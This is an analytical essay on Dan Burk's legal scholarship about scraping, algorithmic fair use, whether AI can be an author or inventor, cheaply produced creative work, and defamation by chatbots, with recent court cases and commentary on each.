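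Replying to Epstein on behalf of a group of law professors, Lemley wrote that under Epstein's rule, internet users would need advance permission from everyone they wanted to contact and from the owner of every server along the way. Two companies such as eBay and Bidder's Edge could plausibly bargain as Epstein suggested, but such bargaining is hard to imagine for ordinary email. The majority did not settle the dispute and left the legislature to decide whether to create a new property right.

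The claim has since come up in disputes over scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. In 2022 a federal appeals court decided that scraping public pages probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law, but said website owners might still be able to sue for trespass to chattels. Reddit included the claim when it sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting Reddit users' posts. It alleged that Anthropic's software had visited its site more than 100,000 times since July 2024, about as many times as Bidder's Edge visited eBay in a day.

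*Hamidi* makes such claims difficult in California. In 2024 a federal judge there dismissed a trespass claim by X, formerly Twitter, against the data seller Bright Data because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers. Scrapers can take valuable data while hardly slowing the computers that hold it. A company that objects mainly to losing control of the data has much the same problem as Intel, because its loss is not damage to a machine.

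### Can software decide what is fair use?

In *Algorithmic Fair Use* (2019), Burk asked whether software can decide if a particular use of a copyrighted work is fair. Courts are applying the fair use doctrine to a separate question, whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works.

Fair use lets people use a copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, for example to criticise or parody it. A US court weighs four factors:

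- The purpose and character of the use.
- The nature of the original work.
- How much of the work the person used, and how important that part was.
- The effect on the market for the work.

Burk had worked on the problem since 2001, when he and Julie Cohen of Georgetown University wrote about music, films and books sold with digital locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 generally forbids breaking such locks. A teacher who needs a film clip for a lesson may therefore have a right to use it but no lawful way to copy it. Burk and Cohen proposed that publishers program their locks to permit some copying that is nearly always acceptable. For other uses, publishers would leave keys with a trusted outside body, and people could apply to it for access. Burk and Cohen wanted people involved because they thought "only human intelligence, reviewing the unique circumstances of a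 particular use" could tell whether the use was likely to be fair (quoted in Yu 2020, *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*).

By 2019 the main concern had shifted from digital locks to filters. Platforms such as YouTube compare uploads with a library of copyrighted material, and the software can block a match before any court has considered fair use. Few users challenge these decisions, because it is much easier to remove a video than to contest the removal. YouTube reported 722 million claims through its Content ID system in the first half of 2021. Users disputed about 0.5% of them and won 60% of the resolved disputes. That success rate suggests that many claims were wrong, although users probably dispute the weakest claims most often.

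### The dancing baby

Stephanie Lenz's dispute with Universal Music shows what a fair use filter would have to do. Lenz posted a 29-second YouTube video of her baby dancing with Prince's song "Let's Go Crazy" playing in the background. Universal demanded the video's removal under the DMCA, which requires a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. Lenz sued, and a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before making such a demand.

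In its 2015 opinion the court also suggested that computer algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use when there is too much material for people to review. It withdrew the passage the next year. Universal had searched for and assessed the video manually, without software. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the video was fair use.

Software could easily measure the length of the clip and look up that the song is a creative work, which counts against Lenz. The other two factors are harder. To judge the purpose, the software would have to recognise that the video is about a child and that the song happens to be playing. To judge the market effect, it would have to estimate whether anyone would watch the video instead of buying the song, and whether Universal could have sold Lenz a licence. The last question is partly circular, because Universal can charge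 for home videos only if they are not fair use. Someone has to decide whether that lost fee counts, because more accurate measurements of the video cannot settle it.

### Burk's argument step by step

Burk first argued that rules are easier to automate than standards. A programmer has to work in advance, as a legislature does when it writes a rule, whereas a court applies a standard only after a dispute arises. US law lets a non-profit farming organisation perform certain music at its annual fair, and Burk could imagine a program that used location data and event calendars to check whether this exception applied. He found it much harder to imagine one that could tell whether a short excerpt was the "heart" of a book, as the Supreme Court once had to decide.

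Machine learning offers a way around this difficulty, because nobody has to write out the standard. A program could look for patterns in past fair use rulings, which researchers had found to be fairly predictable. Burk replied that such a program would detect only numbers that resemble those from earlier cases. He recalled an analyst's finding that butter production in Bangladesh closely tracked the US stock market. A person has to dismiss that correlation as meaningless, and would likewise have to decide which patterns in the rulings were legally relevant.

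Even a program that matched the law perfectly might become outdated when the law changed. In 1994, for example, the Supreme Court gave new importance to whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or meaning to the original. A program trained on earlier cases would not reflect such a change until someone updated it. Burk thought updates would cause further problems, because they can alter a complex system in ways its designers did not intend.

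He also argued that copyright owners and platforms would probably build any fair use filter, because users lack the money and access to do so. Their engineers would make policy choices, such as how to model the market or how much weight to give the length of a clip, without answering to the public as officials do. Human review would not solve the problem, because reviewing every decision would cancel the savings from automation. Copyright owners would also worry more about infringing videos that the filter let through than about fair ones that it blocked.

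Burk's main concern was that people would adapt to the filter. Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film for YouTube, said he spent about a week privately uploading clips to see which ones the detection system caught. He then edited his videos to avoid detection, which influenced the length of his clips, the order of the shots and even which studios' films he used. Viewers could take these choices for his style, although many were ways of avoiding software that did not assess fair use.

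In an older example that did not involve software, educators and publishers agreed on guidelines for classroom photocopying while Congress was revising copyright law in 1976. A teacher could copy a poem of under 250 words, for instance, or up to 1,000 words or 10% of a longer prose work, whichever was less. Congress never enacted these limits, and fair use probably allowed more, but schools adopted them because they were easier to follow than the four-factor test for fair use. Copyright owners then cited them in court as the boundary of fair use, and some judges agreed. Burk expected a fair use filter to have the same effect, but more strongly. This history is the best evidence for his prediction, although it shows only that a simple substitute can displace a legal standard.

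It also explains a change in his view. In 2001 he and Cohen were willing to build some simple permissions into digital locks. By 2019 he had become wary of such compromises and concluded that "algorithmic fair use simply cannot be fair use at all".

### Is a cheap, crude right better than an expensive one?

Christopher Sprigman, reviewing a draft of the essay in Jotwell, agreed that automation would probably make fair use more like a list of rules, but he was less sure that this would be a loss. Fair use is flexible, but only people with the money and motivation to fight in federal court can rely on it. A filter that applied cruder rules at almost no cost might help many more people. Sprigman thought much would depend on who wrote the rules, whether users had a say, and whether anyone had to revise them regularly.

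This is a strong objection, because Burk himself accepted that existing filters had deprived most users of fair use in practice. For someone like Lenz, a program that reliably allowed home videos with background music would be better than a lawsuit lasting years. Giving users a say may not be enough, since educators helped negotiate the photocopying guidelines and the limits still became rigid. One possible safeguard is to let software approve uses but never reject them, and to send everything else to a person. That would be close to the 2001 proposal but would bring back much of the cost that filters are meant to save.

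### What language models change

Some steps in Burk's argument depended on the software of 2019. Yu, who favoured more automation, listed three main arguments made by sceptics: the state of the technology, changes in creative behaviour, and the biases and errors of automated systems. Large language models have since weakened the first. They can read a description of Lenz's video and discuss all four fair use factors without a programmer defining any of them.

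Researchers have also compared such models with judges. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant was and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Their 2026 follow-up used a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident, with some versions calling for a rule and others for a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 judges did so about half the time.

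These results count against Burk's claim that standards resist automation, but neither experiment concerned fair use. The researchers could also compare decisions with a correct answer, while a close fair use case may have none until a court rules. Some of the judges who departed from the researchers' answer may have made mistakes, and others may have been using the discretion that a standard is supposed to give them.

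Burk's point about changes in the law is now weaker too. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed transformative use in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. An operator could give a language model that opinion on the day it appeared, without retraining the model. But decisions could still be inconsistent, because replacing one model with another could change the result for the same video.

Burk's distinction between a correlation and a judgement is partly about technology and partly about authority. A model may now be able to explain why butter production is irrelevant to share prices. But even if it predicted every ruling correctly, its answer would not bind anyone as a court's does, and a user could appeal only if the platform or the law provided that right.

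The concern about designers applies whatever the technology. A platform that uses an excellent model must still decide how confident the model should be before it blocks a video, and the platform has more to fear from a large record company than from a parent with a camera. People can also still adapt to a better model. Zhou knew that YouTube's filter was crude and treated it as an obstacle, but a system that explained its decisions in terms of the four factors would be easier to mistake for the law.

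## Whether AI can be an author, inventor or speaker

Burk doubted that software could judge fair use, and in four articles published between 2020 and 2024 he denied that it could be an author, an inventor or a speaker. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a misleading name for a set of statistical tools, which repeatedly adjust a model to fit a large body of data until it meets a target that people have chosen. The results may surprise the user, but he saw no more reason to credit the tool than to credit a paintbrush or a screwdriver. Only some of his legal conclusions depend on this view of the technology.

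### The wind and the paint cans

US copyright belongs at first to whoever fixes original expression in a lasting form, and "original" mainly means that the expression originated with that person. Burk (2020), in *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, By Jackson Pollock*, argued that finding the author therefore means tracing causes. But every work has countless causes, including the painter's childhood crayons and first sight of the ocean. Courts face the same problem after an accident, and they solve it by choosing a proximate cause, the one that the law treats as responsible. Burk thought that copyright law already relied on the same idea, mostly implicitly.

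A work must trace back to its author through two chains of causes, one from an idea in the author's mind to the expression in the finished work, and the other from a bodily act to the paint on the canvas. A copyist makes every brushstroke but is not the author, because the expression came from someone else. An assistant who follows a painter's instructions stroke by stroke also makes every mark, but the law treats the painter as the author.

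Burk tested this idea on 36 short scenes about an imaginary version of Jackson Pollock, the American painter known for dripping and flinging paint. In one, Pollock leaves a window open, and the wind knocks over cans of paint that splash onto a canvas. He helped to cause the picture, and if the canvas had belonged to someone else, he might have to pay damages for his carelessness. But neither he nor anyone else is its author, because nothing he imagined led to it. In the next scene, he notices that the day is blustery and leaves the window open so that the wind will knock the paint onto the canvas. He is the author of this picture, even if it looks the same as the first, because he is using the wind as a tool.

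Burk borrowed criminal law's distinction between general and specific intent. Pollock must intend to make a painting, but he doesn't have to foresee or intend where each drop lands. A bodily act is not enough without the intent to make a painting. If Pollock trips over a ladder and spills the paint, or attacks the canvas with a brush while dreaming of a sword fight, he makes the marks himself but expresses nothing.

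In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), an appeals court suggested that an artist who likes an unintended variation may adopt it afterwards and claim it as his own. Burk accepted this for details that arise while someone is making a work, but not for a whole picture that came about by accident. In his view, someone who bought Pollock's old studio, cut out a paint-spattered piece of the floor and displayed it would not become an author either. The line between a detail and a whole picture is a matter of degree, and Burk conceded that if Pollock hung a canvas he had painted by accident in a gallery, probably nobody would ask how he had made it.

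### From paint machines to neural networks

In later scenes Burk replaced the wind with machines, animals and finally AI:

| Scene | Author | Burk's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock builds a machine that throws paint at random, and switches it on | Pollock | He wanted a random pattern and arranged for one |
| An assistant chooses the colours and positions the machine; Pollock only switches it on | The assistant | Pollock contributed no expression |
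| The machine short-circuits before Pollock has finished setting it up | Nobody | The fault breaks the chain of causes |
| Feral hogs charge through the studio and upset the paint | Nobody | The hogs are a natural force, like the wind |
| Pollock trains an AI system on his own paintings and has it produce a new one | Pollock | He chose the data and settings and started the process |
| After Pollock's death, a computer scientist does the same with his paintings | The scientist, for whatever is original | Pollock's style is an idea, which anyone may use |

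The author is easy to identify in Burk's last two scenes because one person does everything. With a commercial image generator, the work is divided among a company's engineers, who build the model, the many artists whose pictures it learns from, and the user who types a request. Burk said only that the author would be one or more of the people close enough to the output, and that sometimes nobody would be.

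In another of his scenes, Pollock explains his methods to an assistant, who then paints a picture independently. The assistant is the author, because Pollock supplied only methods and ideas. This suggests that if an image generator takes the assistant's place, the user isn't the author either, having supplied only ideas. The generator can't be an author, so the picture has none. A user who specified the picture closely or reworked it afterwards would have a better claim to authorship.

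The courts agree with Burk that a machine cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that authors must be human under the Copyright Act because it measures the length of a copyright by the author's life and provides for the author's heirs. They therefore did not have to decide whether the system was creative. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the system, but the appeals court held that he had raised this too late, so the decision gives little guidance on when a person who uses AI is an author.

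The Copyright Office took a stricter view than Burk on that question in a January 2025 report. It concluded that with current systems, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. People can still protect their own material where it remains visible in the output, as well as their changes to the output and their creative arrangement of it. When some people cited Pollock in support of users, the Office replied that he chose the colours, the layers and the place of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. In Burk's example of Pollock on a windy day, Pollock need not do any of this. He is the author because he set up the process and kept the final say over the result.

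The difference could matter to Jason Allen, who sued after the Office refused to register a prize-winning picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He says he entered at least 624 prompts to make it. Allen meant to make a picture and rejected hundreds of versions before accepting one, which on Burk's account counts in his favour. But choosing among finished pictures is a little like choosing a piece of the studio floor, and the Office could use that example against him.

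### Who invents what a machine finds?

US patent law defines invention as a mental act called conception, in which the inventor forms a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. In *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, Burk (2021) reasoned that a machine cannot conceive anything because it has no mind. He thought biotechnology already offered an answer to the concern that the results of AI research would therefore have no inventor.

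His example was the hybridoma, a cell made by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. It keeps dividing and producing a single antibody, but nobody can predict which antibody a fusion will yield, so researchers may need hundreds of fusions to find a useful one. No one proposed naming the cell as an inventor. Under patent law, researchers conceive the invention when they recognise what the cell has made. Burk applied the same rule to AI, so that the inventor is the person who first understands what the output is and what it is for.

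He treated responsibility for infringement in the same way. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a farmer who had grown patented soybeans from seed argued that the beans had copied themselves. The Supreme Court held him responsible because he had planted and tended them. Burk concluded that people who run an AI system would likewise be responsible if it made something that infringed a patent. Inventors who can't describe a cell line in words may deposit a sample for others to use, and Burk suggested that inventors of an AI system that nobody fully understands could deposit a working copy or its training data.

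Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued the opposite and worked with a group of patent attorneys who filed test applications naming Thaler's AI system as the inventor. He argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage people to build and use inventive machines, and that naming the machine would stop people from taking credit for work they had not done. Under his proposal, the machine's owner would own the patent. Burk replied that machines do not respond to money. This is true but does not answer Abbott's argument, which was about the people who pay for the machines. A better reply is that those people can already patent whatever they recognise as an invention.

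The patent lawyer Dennis Crouch (2022), in *I am Individual*, raised a different objection to the argument. He thought AI systems regularly contributed enough to count as joint inventors if the law allowed it, and pointed out that a joint inventor need not have conceived the whole invention. The law does not allow it, because the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the Patent Act means a human being. In November 2025 the Patent Office replaced its earlier guidance with a simpler rule close to Burk's. Under the new rule, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention.

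Neither Burk nor the Office fully dealt with a system whose output includes an explanation of the result. A hybridoma produces an antibody with no indication of its use, so recognising the antibody's value takes skill. A language model's output may include a molecule, its use and the reasons it should work, so the first person to "recognise" that invention may only have read about it. Patent law does not treat someone who learns of an invention from another person as its inventor, and it is not obvious why learning of it from a machine should be different.

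The two men also disagreed about obviousness. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott proposed that once inventive machines are in common use, the law should judge obviousness by what such a machine would find obvious. As the machines improved, fewer inventions would qualify, until patents as we know them ended. Burk thought that would be worth celebrating, because a world in which research always succeeded would not need patents. But he did not expect it to happen, because the test is whether an ordinary practitioner would have arrived at the particular invention claimed, not whether AI would have found some solution. This is a good account of the test, but fewer inventions will pass it as the systems improve. If several widely available models all produce the same molecule when asked, that particular molecule is probably obvious.

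### When creation is cheap

By 2023 Burk thought that scholars were spending too much time on whether machines could be authors. *Cheap Creativity and What It Will Do* (Burk, 2023) starts from the usual economic case for patents and copyrights, that they protect things that are expensive to create and cheap to copy. Earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet, strengthened the case for protection by making copying cheaper. AI weakens that case by making creation cheaper. A film producer who can generate a score has lower costs to recover than one who must hire a composer.

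Burk compared AI output to rayon, an artificial substitute for silk that is good enough for many purposes and better for some. When factories made goods plentiful in Victorian Britain, William Morris and his circle reacted by selling handmade furniture and wallpaper, and buyers came to prize small flaws as signs of a human maker. Burk saw the same pattern in craft beer and local food. He expected buyers to value human creative work in a similar way and to pay for its "authenticity". This comes from the story attached to an object, so even a flawless machine-made copy can lack it.

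A buyer usually can't tell whether a person made a picture or a novel, just as a diner can't taste whether coffee is fair trade. Buyers have to rely on a label, so Burk predicted that trademarks and similar forms of certification would become more important than patents and copyrights. He did not think trademark law was ready for this, because it guarantees only that a product comes from an approved source. The owner of a soft drink brand can replace cane sugar with corn syrup, and the owner of a band's name can tour with a new singer, whether or not fans think the result is authentic.

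Labels of the kind he had in mind soon appeared. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark relies largely on authors being honest about how they wrote their books, so a reader who doubts an author has little reason to trust it.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity*, found that people valued art less when it was labelled as made by AI, even if they could not tell it from human work. But what people say in an experiment may differ from what they buy. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that after an online image marketplace began to accept AI-generated pictures, sales rose and the supply of pictures made without AI shrank. Both results are compatible with Burk's argument, since someone who needs a picture of an office for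 a brochure wants a cheap picture rather than a human-made one. But they suggest that the premium for human work may support only those artists whose buyers care who the artist is.

The argument also applies less well to patents than to copyright. Even if AI makes it cheap to find a promising molecule, clinical trials will still be expensive, so a drug company will need protection from imitators almost as much as before.

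### Can a chatbot commit libel?

In "Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker" (2024), Burk argued that a chatbot's output, although made of real words, is much like asemic writing, which looks like writing but has no meaning. As Lawfare reported, he compared the output to patterns in clouds or the sound inside a seashell, which people may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Defamation requires a false statement about someone that harms their reputation, so if a chatbot states nothing, a libel claim over its output fails, however damaging the words appear. A person who repeats those words as fact does make a statement and could be liable.

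The teaching notes *AI and Defamation* call this the "most pungent argument" that AI output lacks the meaning that defamation needs. The obvious reply is that reputations depend on what readers believe. Unlike the shape of a cloud, a chatbot's false description of a job applicant as a thief may well lead an employer to reject them. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, took the philosophical questions about meaning and knowledge seriously, but noted that lawyers need not accept philosophers' answers, since the law already treats corporations as capable of defamation. Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?*, tentatively suggested that an AI company might be liable if it knew its system was producing a particular falsehood and refused to act.

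In May 2025, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first major US case on the question. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the journalist knew ChatGPT might make things up, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) stresses that only one person saw the accusation and that he immediately realised it was false.

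OpenAI won, but not on Burk's theory that chatbot output never states anything. That theory would make the journalist's knowledge and the warnings he had seen irrelevant, whereas the court treated both as important. A plaintiff could therefore have a stronger case if readers believed the falsehood. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, made such a claim against Google in 2025. It alleged that customers had cancelled contracts after Google's AI summaries included a false report that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

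Burk's position could also hurt AI companies. The First Amendment protects speech, and output that carries no message has a weak claim to that protection. Salib (2024) argued that AI outputs are not protected speech, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) reached a similar conclusion because the systems have no intentions. A company that escaped libel law because its system's output carries no message might still face claims for negligence or for selling a defective product. Scholars reviewed in Jotwell have explored both kinds of claim. The mother of a boy who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A federal judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let product liability claims proceed.

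Opponents defend First Amendment protection on other grounds. Lawfare compared AI companies, which choose the training data and adjust the results, to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial line. *The Listener's First Amendment* relies instead on the user's right to receive information, which does not require the machine to be a speaker. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* dismisses the search for a human speaker as a "misguided side quest". These arguments would not rule out libel suits, because the First Amendment does not protect defamation, as Lyons (2026) pointed out in *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*.

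### If the machines are intelligent after all

Burk wrote in 2021 that there was "no serious prospect" of machines with general cognitive abilities, and that machine learning systems find only what people design them to find. In 2023 he added that such systems were unlikely ever to replace human creative work completely. Later evidence counts against the first two claims. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that one of its models had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once, and many results in computer science had rested on the assumption that no algorithm this fast existed. People built and trained the model, but they did not design it to find this algorithm, which they did not know.

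The third claim is harder to test. A mathematical discovery does not show that a model can replace a novelist, and if readers want a book because a particular person wrote it, improving the model will not meet that demand. Burk also believed that a system without self-awareness could not be truly creative, and a proof is not evidence for or against self-awareness.

Burk's conclusion that a machine can't be an author rests on the statute, so it would hold even if all his premises failed. He granted that hogs have some intelligence and a will of their own, and still denied that they could be authors. After *Thaler v. Vidal*, the conclusion that a machine can't be an inventor also rests on the statute, although his own argument that a machine has no mind would be in doubt if the premises failed. His prediction about cheap creativity doesn't depend on them. He said there that whether AI is "truly"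 creative was beside the point, and a more capable system would only make creation cheaper.

Finding a human author would become harder, however. In another of the Pollock scenes, the assistant ignores his instructions, moves the machine and picks different colours. The assistant, not Pollock, is then the author, even though Pollock's orders started the process. A model that makes most of the creative decisions is more like this assistant than like a paintbrush. Since the law won't recognise the model as an author, more of its work would be in the public domain by Burk's own reasoning.

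The libel argument depends most on his view of the technology. It is hard to maintain that a system's words are like patterns in clouds when the same system can write a proof that experts and proof-checking software accept. Burk could still say that a system can produce a correct proof without meaning it, just as a calculator can give the right answer without asserting anything. But a court could hold a company responsible without settling that question. In *Bowman*, which Burk himself relied on, the farmer was liable for what his beans did, even though beans cannot mean anything.
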